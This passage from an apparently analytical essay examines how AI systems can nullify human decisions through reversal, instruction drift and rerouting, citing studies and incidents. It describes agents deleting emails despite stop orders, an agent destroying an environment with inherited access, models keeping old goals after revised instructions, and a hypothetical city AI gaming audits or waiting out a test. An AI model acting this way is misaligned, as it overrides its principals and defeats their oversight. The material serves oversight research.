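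Powers also stresses that control systems control what they sense. If the AI system's only information about the parks comes from the city's accounts, it will return recorded spending to its target. It would not counteract the work of residents who weed the flower beds themselves, since that work never appears in the accounts. But this limit could also hurt residents, because the system could keep spending on target while the parks deteriorated.

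The test can't identify who or what is holding the outcome steady. Park spending would also move less than expected if finance officials were trimming it by hand, a state law capped it, or the residents had changed their minds and voted for cuts. An outcome can pass the test even if nobody wants it. For example, the outflow of a bathtub passes, although a bathtub has no target.

An auditor could test whether the AI is responsible by repeating the push with the system's power over the budget suspended. If spending then rises by the full 8 points, the system was at least a necessary part of what held it down. The test would not show who chose the target, which may have been the city council. A quick test can also miss a slow feedback loop, or an AI that waits for the test to end before it corrects anything.

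### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off West Java, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes almost second by second how people made corrections that a machine then reversed. The machine was ordinary automation following fixed rules, not AI.

The automation was MCAS, which turns the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail when a sensor indicates that the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. At one point during the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees while the right one read −3. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes the investigators' finding that relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.

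The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on their control columns, and using the switches also reset it. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. These are some of the cycles in the flight log. The lower the trim reading, the more strongly the nose tends to drop.

| Start (UTC) | Nose-down push | Pilots' nose-up correction | Trim recorded (units) |
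|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | 6 seconds | 7 seconds, then 1 | 6.3 |
| 23:26:00 | 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.6 |
| 23:28:01 | 7 seconds | 7 seconds | 5.3 |
| 23:30:18 | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 5.5 |
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

From 23:25:27 to the end of the recording, less than six and a half minutes later, the log lists 26 nose-down pushes, about one every 15 seconds. The aviation site AirInsight gives the same count. In nine of the first ten cycles, the next push came about five seconds after the pilots released their switches.

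Each correction therefore had a large effect in the intended direction but lost it within seconds. Together, the corrections still kept the aircraft flying. For five minutes the captain's corrections roughly matched the pushes, and the trim readings stayed between 4.5 and 6.3. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In under a minute the trim fell from 5.4 to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

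Constant effort against a feedback loop can hold an outcome in place, but only while the effort lasts. Residents who had to vote for their park again every spring would keep it only as long as they kept voting for it. MCAS would have stopped if the sensor reading had dropped below a threshold, but the false reading stayed high, so no movement of the nose was enough to stop the system.

The system had also pushed the nose down repeatedly on the aircraft's previous flight, the night before. According to AirInsight, the captain of that flight switched off the automatic trim. This worked where 26 rounds of correction on flight 610 had failed, because it stopped the system from pushing the nose down again. The crew of flight 610 had less chance of thinking of this than the comparison suggests. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and that its safety assessment assumed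 they would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds.

### Penalties that reward undoing

An AI may also undo its own work because of a safety measure. Researchers who train AI agents by reward have long worried about side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stood on the shortest route. One response is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

$$\text{reward} = r - \beta\, d(s, s')$$

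Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state of the world, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

An obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts an intact vase as a deviation at every later step. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent learned to lift the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt to break,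 which the researchers call offsetting. The penalty caused this behavior, since an agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe. Versions that counted only irreversible losses avoided offsetting, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset.

A city's AI system with this kind of penalty could open the park after the vote, collect its reward, and then let a developer build the flats that would have been built if the system had done nothing. It could do this without preferring flats. To the residents, the result would look the same as a reversal by a system with its own plan for the plot.

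If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent may undo what people do for themselves. In another simulated world, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. Two of the three types of penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt, although the agent could reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish.

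To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues support comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the park is open, the baseline includes it, so closing it would count as a new deviation. Every penalty with this baseline passed the vase test. To catch delayed harm, such as from putting a vase on a belt, the method also has to project both worlds forward with the agent inactive.

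They acknowledge that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the penalty would ignore coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The fix probably also removes some useful offsetting. A system that digs up a path to mend a pipe ought to fill the trench afterwards, but after the digging, the baseline includes the open trench, so the penalty gives the system no reason to fill it. The fix also doesn't affect a system whose task reward favours flats, since such a system would gain from closing the park even with a perfect penalty.

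Newer work has largely kept the comparison with inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a no-action scenario as a common baseline in this research. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version to avoid penalizing one action repeatedly or penalizing inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) focuses on the weight of the penalty and adjusts it while the system runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

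The penalty's weight matters because a penalty can also stop an agent from doing what people asked. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, did not complete their task in any run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a narrower penalty on language-model agents that could grant favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, and the share of favours the agents granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

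A penalty on a named harm seems safer for human choices than a penalty on change in general, because it gives an agent no reason to undo a harmless favour. But someone has to name the harm in advance, and general penalties exist because designers can't list every harm.

### A correction that held for three days

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on trials around Tübingen for years, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Microsoft promised Bavaria's data protection officer that it would delete the false content. Bernklau told The Register that the deletion "only lasted three days" (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he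 covered*, 2024). heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* also reports that the accusations disappeared at first and came back a few days later.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 failures in people's dealings with AI systems. They put the Copilot case among 42 in which the people affected could not undo or correct the harm, or get any real remedy. What Copilot said about Bernklau changed after the correction and then returned to its old state, as in a reversal. But nothing in the reporting suggests that Copilot had a target for what it said, or that any process detected the correction and counteracted it.

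Bernklau attributes the claims to his decades of court reports, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A language model generates text from statistical patterns, and his name repeatedly appeared next to those crimes. If he is right, Microsoft's fix suppressed the answers for a while but left their source in place, which would be closer to drift than to reversal. Alternatively, a software update may have overwritten the fix. Microsoft told The Register only that it had taken "appropriate and immediate action".

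Powers's test could narrow this down. Microsoft could use the same method to correct a harmless detail about Bernklau, such as his birthplace. If that correction also vanished within days, the method itself would be the likely problem. If it lasted while the false accusations returned, something specific to the accusations would be regenerating them, though not necessarily a target.

The test would need many repeated questions each day, because Copilot's answers varied even when nobody had corrected anything. When the reporter for The Register asked twice for a list of their own articles, Copilot first returned invented titles and then links to real ones. Without similar checks on people whose answers Microsoft had left alone, even the three good days are weak evidence that the fix worked.

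Bernklau later found that Copilot seemed to have blocked his name completely. Such a block may well last longer than the deletion did, but it also prevents Copilot from giving correct answers about him.

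## Drift: how instructions lose their force while an AI keeps working

An instruction can also lose its force even when nothing opposes it. Suppose the city's AI system is a language model, and the residents' vote reaches it as a one-line instruction to keep the plot open as green space. At every step, the model produces its next action from a working record of its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its own actions. The vote affects that action only while the line is still in the record and still influences the model's output alongside everything else there. Training also shapes the model's behaviour, and later training can undo the effects of earlier training.

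### A rule that drops out of the record

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs an agent shortens the record when it gets long, a process called context compaction. Often a language model summarizes the older parts, and a summary meant to keep the work going tends to preserve the state of the task but lose the standing rules.

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. The instruction worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Wang and colleagues report that the agent deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and stopped it.

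Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. While the agent was deleting, she sent it several orders to stop. Those messages were only minutes old, so the loss of her first instruction doesn't explain why they had no effect.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 1,323 simulated sessions with seven models and nine tasks. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does a long stretch of harmless work before receiving a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final action, for example the address on the email. No model broke the rule while it was still in context, but after a single compaction the models broke it in 30 percent of runs.

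The counterfactual test also requires runs without the rule, which Chen included. In those runs, the models took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time. The rule's effect was therefore 47 percentage points while it was in view and 17 points after compaction.

| Model | Violations with no rule (%) | Violations after compaction (%) | Effect left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 4 | 59 |
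| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 | −22 |
| All seven | 47 | 30 | 17 |

Chen concludes from the negative values that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. That may be right, but each percentage for a single model is based on 27 runs, so a 22-point gap between two of them could easily be chance.

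A separate language model judged whether the rule was still present in each shortened record. Agents never broke the rule when it was present, but broke it in 38 percent of runs when it was missing. That comparison includes some runs in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summary. When three judges rescored 81 runs with compaction, the rates were 0 and 40 percent. The 40 percent rate is close to the 47 percent among agents that never had the rule, so compaction seems to either preserve the rule's effect in a given run or remove most of it. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0 to 78 percent.

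Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation. They rose by 50 points on average for five such rules, including a $100 spending limit and a ban on emails in any language but English, compared with 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. But models often refuse requests to break those norms even without a rule. An operator who forbids such requests is therefore mostly lucky, in Barry's terms, and the low figure is weak evidence that the operator's instruction still had an effect. A vote for a park is more like the spending limit, because a model has no reason to keep one particular plot green unless the record contains the vote.

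Chen also tested the cause directly with GLM-5.1. The model never broke a visible rule, even in a long, unshortened record. It broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when given a summary without the rule, and in no runs when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

A further test paired each of three models as summariser with each of the same three as agent. After a GLM summary, the agents' violation rates were 7 to 13 percent. After a Claude summary they were 47 to 60 percent, and after a DeepSeek summary 33 to 93 percent. Chen takes this to mean that the summariser causes the violations, not the agent. The summariser clearly matters, but the agent seems to matter too, because with DeepSeek's summaries the DeepSeek agent broke the rule almost three times as often as the Claude agent. An auditor who tests only the agent would miss the summariser's effect.

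Violations returned to 0 percent in all seven models when the software re-inserted the rule word for word after every compaction. The rule was only about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and agents still completed 99 percent of the actions that the rules allowed. In three models, the effect of compaction also depended on where the rule first appeared. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the operator's system message, which the software preserved, but raised it by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from a user.

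Re-insertion works only for rules that someone can state in a quotable sentence. It could also preserve a rule for too long. If the residents later vote for housing, somebody has to remove the old rule, or the system will keep receiving it.

### A rule that later material outweighs

A rule can stay in the record and still lose its effect. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials in which 12 models helped debug a simulated web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy with eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the model received a request for a written account of the incident, and a program checked its reply against all eight rules. The policy stayed in the record throughout,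 and the record stayed well within the length these models can process.

These are some of the results for Mistral Large 3 in the trials without any added material, as percentages of replies that complied.

| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | Never "however" | Incident number included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 53 | 93 | 90 | 100 |
| 13 | 37 | 73 | 97 | 100 |
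| 16 | 33 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| 20 | 27 | 80 | 93 | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 53 | 100 | 100 |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points had halved by turn 13, while the incident number appeared every time. An auditor who looked for the number to check that the policy still worked would have passed every reply, including the 63 percent that broke the ban at turn 13. The city's AI system could similarly mislead people if it cited the residents' vote at the top of each annual plan. Citing the vote would take no effort and conflict with none of the system's other goals, whereas keeping flats off the plot would take effort and conflict with some of them. An auditor should therefore measure the outcome people chose rather than look for signs that the system still has their choice on file.

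Gamage's results support a narrower claim than the paper's general conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Gamage recorded compliance rule by rule for only four models. In Mistral, two of the five prohibitions account for most of the decline, and compliance with the ban on "however" stayed high. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60 to 10 percent, but it also left out a required closing tag in more than half of its replies at every depth. Nemotron showed no steady decline, and Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in all of these trials.

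There were also no trials without the policy, so the percentages don't quite measure its effect. A model that rarely writes "however" in incident reports would usually comply with that ban even without the policy.

Gamage's explanation is that the policy competes with a growing amount of other text for the model's attention. In a statistical analysis, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Another possibility is that the model copies its earlier replies, which all contain the incident number and so provide an example to follow. A reply without bullet points, however, contains nothing to remind the model to avoid them. Gamage's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

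All eight rules concern formatting because a program can check formatting rules exactly. They stand in for rules such as never revealing a password, but nobody has yet shown that the two kinds decay at the same rate. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but doesn't report a test of this. Chen's results make the advice plausible, although re-inserting a missing rule differs from repeating one that is already there.

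### Earlier behaviour as a pattern to follow

An agent's mistakes stay in its record and can lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and finds that a model keeps working correctly for longer if it sees only its most recent turns. Asking the model to check its own work does not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the research on self-conditioning found it in both small and large models, but not when the models reasoned at length before answering.

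Shortening the record removes old instructions along with old mistakes. To remove only the mistakes, a designer would have to re-insert the instructions, as Chen did.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether an agent also picks up lapses from another agent. Their agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while emails from stakeholders urge them to care about emissions instead. No stock serves both goals. The drift score at step $t$ is

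$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps, with ten runs per model, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while drift in every newer model stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted, with the same instructions still in place. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally moved even more money into the wrong stocks over the next ten steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal.

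In a harder version, the instructions were to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the green stocks they already held. If a city system behaved like this after a vote for a park, it would stop approving flats on the plot but leave the ones it had already built standing.

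An AI's earlier behaviour can also keep it from following revised instructions. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. This failure may be worse than forgetting for people who want to change their minds, because their newest instruction is the one that loses its force.

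The effect depends on the setting. When the agents had to prioritize patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recovered. The tests also covered only choices between two goals and models from 2025 or earlier. Still, the takeover results are a reason for auditors to test an agent with the kind of record it will inherit, because nearly all of the newer models would have looked safe if tested only from a clean start. A direct test of whether a model ranks the operator's instructions above a user's also didn't reliably predict which models would resist drift.

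### Later training that overwrites earlier training

Developers also give a model standing instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. A model that has learned this way to refuse dangerous requests needs no rule in its record. But another company may later fine-tune the same model for its own purposes.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and much larger stage of training on general text. They fine-tuned two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models' scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Scores fell faster in models that had been trained on more good examples. The effect also grew with the size of the model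 and the amount of pretraining.

Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data behind each behaviour. In their idealised account, new training disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is a thousand times as large as the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Unlike reversal, this process involves no target. Ji and colleagues compare it to springs of different stiffness.

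Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different account, in which the pull depends on the model's current state. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force from the new examples and a rebound force from the model itself. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i \left(\tilde{\pi}_i^{+}\right)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_j \left(\tilde{\pi}_j^{-}\right)^2$$

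where $\pi^{+}$ is the probability of an aligned answer and $\pi^{-}$ that of a misaligned one. Each sum is large when the model concentrates on a few ways of giving that kind of answer. If both sums equal $c$ and 90 percent of answers are aligned, the force is $-0.8c$, a pull away from alignment. If only 10 percent are aligned, it is $+0.8c$. On this account bad behaviour is also easier to dislodge when it is extreme, and nothing ties the model to its pretraining in particular.

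Huang and colleagues also find that even after later training has weakened a model's alignment, the model relearns it faster than it learned it the first time. An auditor who measured only how often the model refuses dangerous requests might find no remaining effect of the original training, even if a test of relearning speed could detect one.

Even harmless later training can weaken a model's safety. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, for medicine, then law, then programming. None of the three stages aimed to change its safety, but its score on a combined measure of safety, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. When they mixed some safety examples into each stage, the score fell to 64.8. With their own method, it fell to 85.2. That method restricts how much training can change the parts of the model that matter most for safety, and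 retrains the model when a check finds a decline.

Other attempts to preserve earlier training also work by bringing some of it back. Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, finds that training a model to keep matching the original model's outputs largely prevents the erosion, but makes it refuse more harmless requests. In two models, Ruellan also examined an internal direction associated with refusing. Whether a model had kept that direction did not reliably predict whether it still behaved safely, so internal signs of obedience can mislead an auditor just as visible ones can.

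In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small test networks learned to avoid violations almost completely, with a violation probability below 0.007. After 500 rounds of training in a different environment, that probability rose to 0.999. In networks that kept replaying all their earlier examples, it stayed at or below 0.0001. But replay also preserves bad behavior. When the order of the two environments was reversed, networks with full replay still committed violations about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 rounds of corrective training.

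The persistence of early training can therefore help people if that training was good. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining text included positive discussion of AI remained better aligned than others after the same later training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) finds that when a model rewarded for generally beneficial traits is later trained to give bad health advice, its health answers still get worse, but its other behaviour deteriorates much less than it would have without those rewards. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

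### Drift and outdated permissions in reported incidents

Nobody knows how common drift is in ordinary use. Of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, 56 showed behaviour that drifted over repeated interaction, and in 44 a permission extended beyond its original purpose or outlasted it. An incident can fall into both groups. The counts cover only reported cases, so they can't be used to calculate how often drift occurs.

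One of the 56 was an office vending business that Anthropic's Claude ran for three weeks. Its goal was to make a profit, but customers kept persuading it to lower prices and give away stock. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke. No single conversation cancelled the profit goal, and the drift became visible only in the accumulated results. As the owners lost influence, the customers' wishes increasingly decided what the shop did. Testing whether the profit goal still made a difference would require a second shop whose agent started with a different goal and faced the same customers.

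The 44 incidents involving permissions often show the opposite fault, in which an old choice stays in force too long. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored copies of material from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It deleted and rebuilt a working environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Making every human decision last longer would worsen cases like these. Permissions need an end date or a regular check that the person still wants to grant them.

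### What renewed human involvement does

Human attention can fade along with an instruction. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that new users let a coding agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent.

In their own experiment, the researchers put agents in situations where they couldn't finish the task without breaking a documented rule. In one, a user wants a database brought below a size limit, which the agent can do only by deleting records under a legal hold. The safe course is to stop and report the problem. Across three openly available models, agents broke the rule in 38.9 percent of runs. When the researchers added prompts to keep going until the task was done, the figure rose to 68.8 percent.

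They kept those prompts and added a simulated user who responded each time the agent finished a step or tried to stop. A user who expressed trust and told the agent to carry on had almost no effect on the violation rate, which was 65.3 percent of runs. A user who asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, lowered the rate to 41.7 percent. That user never mentioned the rule, so a person may be able to protect an earlier decision without remembering it.

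Lee and colleagues contrast this with a combined rate of 53.7 percent for three "quiet" users: the trusting one, a silent one and one who merely agreed. The trusting user accounts for most of that gap. The other two had rates of about 47 and 49 percent, which aren't clearly different from 41.7 percent with only 144 runs each. The evidence that reassurance is dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that questions work better than silence. All of the runs with a user also included a pause for approval before the agent's first change to a file or database, which may have contributed to the results. The users were scripted. The rule also remained available throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions can bring back a rule that compaction has removed.

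The researchers also tried replacing the user's questions with an instruction to keep written notes on the basis for each decision. In three models with no user present, this lowered the violation rate from 51.4 to 35.4 percent, compared with 25 percent when a user asked for reasons. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes in all 48 runs but broke the rules exactly as often as it had without them.

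## Rerouting: how a choice can stand while the outcome goes another way

An AI system can keep the residents' vote on record, carry it out exactly and still leave them with what they would have had without it. For example, the park opens and stays open, but the district loses the same amount of green space a few streets away.

### A new park and fewer playing fields

Suppose the plot covers 2 hectares, the district has 10 hectares of other green space, and the AI system's target is 10 hectares of green space for the whole district. If housing wins, the system builds the flats and leaves the other green space alone. If the park wins, it opens the park and sells 2 hectares of playing fields to developers over the next four years. This substitution may come from the same kind of feedback loop that cancelled the parks levy, but here the system leaves what people voted on untouched.

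In year five, the vote still has its full effect for residents who wanted a park on that plot, but it has no effect for those who wanted more green space in the district.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains how to follow an effect along one causal path at a time. One of his examples is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause clots, so comparing women on and off the pill mixes the suspected harm with this protective effect. To isolate the harm, we would compare the same woman off and on the pill, keeping her pregnancy status in both cases as it would be off the pill.

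An auditor can do the same with the vote, using three runs. In the first, housing wins and the auditor records what the system does with land elsewhere. In the second, the park wins and the auditor doesn't interfere. In the third, the park wins again, but the auditor makes the system treat the land elsewhere exactly as it did after the housing win.

| Run | Green space on the plot (ha) | Elsewhere (ha) | District total (ha) |
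|---|---|---|---|
| Housing wins | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Park wins | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Park wins, land elsewhere treated as after a housing win | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Write $Y$ for the district total, $a$ for a park win, $b$ for a housing win, and $M_a$ and $M_b$ for what the system does elsewhere after each. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(a, M_a) - Y(b, M_b) = 10 - 10 = 0$$

$$\text{effect through the plot} = Y(a, M_b) - Y(b, M_b) = 12 - 10 = 2$$

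The effect curve should show the total effect, which is zero. The effect through the plot explains why, since the vote added 2 hectares and the sale of the fields removed them. If both effects were zero, the auditor would have to look for the fault on the plot itself.

Pearl points out that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, which makes effects of this kind hard to estimate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that in the settings they study, experiments can't identify them beyond a single time step. An auditor can avoid the problem in a simulated city by rerunning it with the same weather and random numbers, but in a real city the third row of the table is always partly a guess.

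Selling the playing fields isn't necessarily a trick, since every park costs money. If the ballot paper said that the sale would pay for the park, the residents chose that exchange.

### A park in name only

In reinterpretation, the system keeps the words of the decision but changes what they refer to. Suppose the city's rules define a park as planted land that the public can enter. The system builds the flats on pillars, plants the ground underneath and leaves the gates open. The land register lists a park whenever the park wins the vote and never when housing wins, so the vote fully determines what the register lists but has no effect on whether flats stand there.

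This trick also gets past a careful auditor. The planted ground under the flats arguably satisfies "At least four fifths of the plot is open to the public as green space", which had seemed a safe description of the outcome. It would help if residents visited the plot without knowing what the register calls it and said whether it is what they would have meant by a park. Some interpretation is unavoidable, because a ballot paper doesn't settle every detail, such as where the benches go.

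Human officials have long done similar things to voters. In some US states, citizens can propose and pass a law by ballot initiative, without the legislature. In *Stealing the Initiative* (2001), the political scientists Elisabeth Gerber, Arthur Lupia, Mathew McCubbins and Roderick Kiewiet found that officials in California often carried out winning initiatives only in part, and sometimes hardly at all. An initiative needs legislators to fund it, agencies to write rules and local staff to change their work, and many of these people opposed the initiatives they were supposed to carry out. On the book's account, they comply when others would notice and punish disobedience, and when the punishment would be worse for them than complying.

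California's Proposition 227, which voters passed in 1998, required schools to teach children with limited English mainly in English, but let parents request waivers. Some school districts used the waivers to keep many of their bilingual classes, while others closed nearly all of them. The initiative still had a large effect across the state, so partial compliance can leave voters with much of what they chose.

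An AI system that runs a city would probably leave better records than hundreds of officials, which would make disobedience easier to notice. But one system might control every step that used to need the cooperation of people who disagreed.

A law can also lose its effect even when officials apply it faithfully, because circumstances change while the law stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this "policy drift" in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. The US federal minimum wage is a standard example. Congress last raised it in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and by 2024 inflation had removed nearly a third of its value. Hacker stresses that drift is often political, because opponents who lack the votes to repeal a law may still have enough to block updates to it.

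Hacker's drift is closer to rerouting than to the drift of an AI agent's instructions, because the law stays in force. The minimum wage still binds every employer it covers, but prices and market wages increasingly determine how well the lowest-paid workers live, which the law was meant to settle. Similarly, if the residents' vote gave the park a fixed sum each year, an AI system could pay it on time for decades and never propose an increase while the park fell apart.

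### What happens after someone presses "Not interested"

Researchers can test rerouting on recommender systems, the AI that already chooses which videos or posts billions of people see. The user's choice is an instruction to stop showing something.

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested YouTube's controls for Mozilla with data from 22,722 volunteers. Their browser extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video and randomly assigned volunteers to groups that determined which of YouTube's own four signals the button sent. In a control group, the button sent nothing. It worked like a placebo because those volunteers also rejected videos and then kept watching.

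According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos, and the team trained a model to judge the rest. Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each user control prevented, compared with the control group.

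| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The clearest sign of substitution comes from YouTube's most effective button, "Don't recommend channel". YouTube mostly obeyed the instruction, but users still got much of what they had tried to avoid because many similar videos came from other channels. In the control group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Pressing the button lowered that to about 0.1 percent, a drop of roughly three quarters, but it prevented fewer than half of all similar videos.

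The effect of the controls did not change significantly between the first week after a rejection and more than four weeks later. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in general, perhaps because popular videos change. A user who had pressed a button could easily have credited the button with that decline.

YouTube rejected the criticism, saying that the method doesn't account for how its controls work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. The objection is partly fair if YouTube means "Not interested" to remove one video and not everything like it. But it doesn't undermine the randomised comparison, and users who press the button to get rid of a topic still don't get what they want.

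A later audit found a much stronger effect for "Not interested", the button that did worst in Mozilla's test. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic and then tried up to 40 times to remove it. The button removed 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. The accounts pressed it repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they liked. Together, the results suggest that the button works for someone who keeps pressing it on a single topic, but does little for most people. About 44 percent of the users Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know it existed.

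The same audit also found that videos from other channels took the place of those from blocked channels. After accounts repeatedly blocked channels, at most 2 percent of their homepage recommendations were on-topic videos from those channels, but 16 to 24 percent were on-topic videos from others. No control significantly reduced on-topic videos in the list beside a playing video. But the accounts always checked that list next to a video on the topic, so related suggestions there are unsurprising.

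Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came closest to the test that uses two copies of a city. They copied one TikTok account's viewing history into several new accounts, then made those accounts behave differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested".

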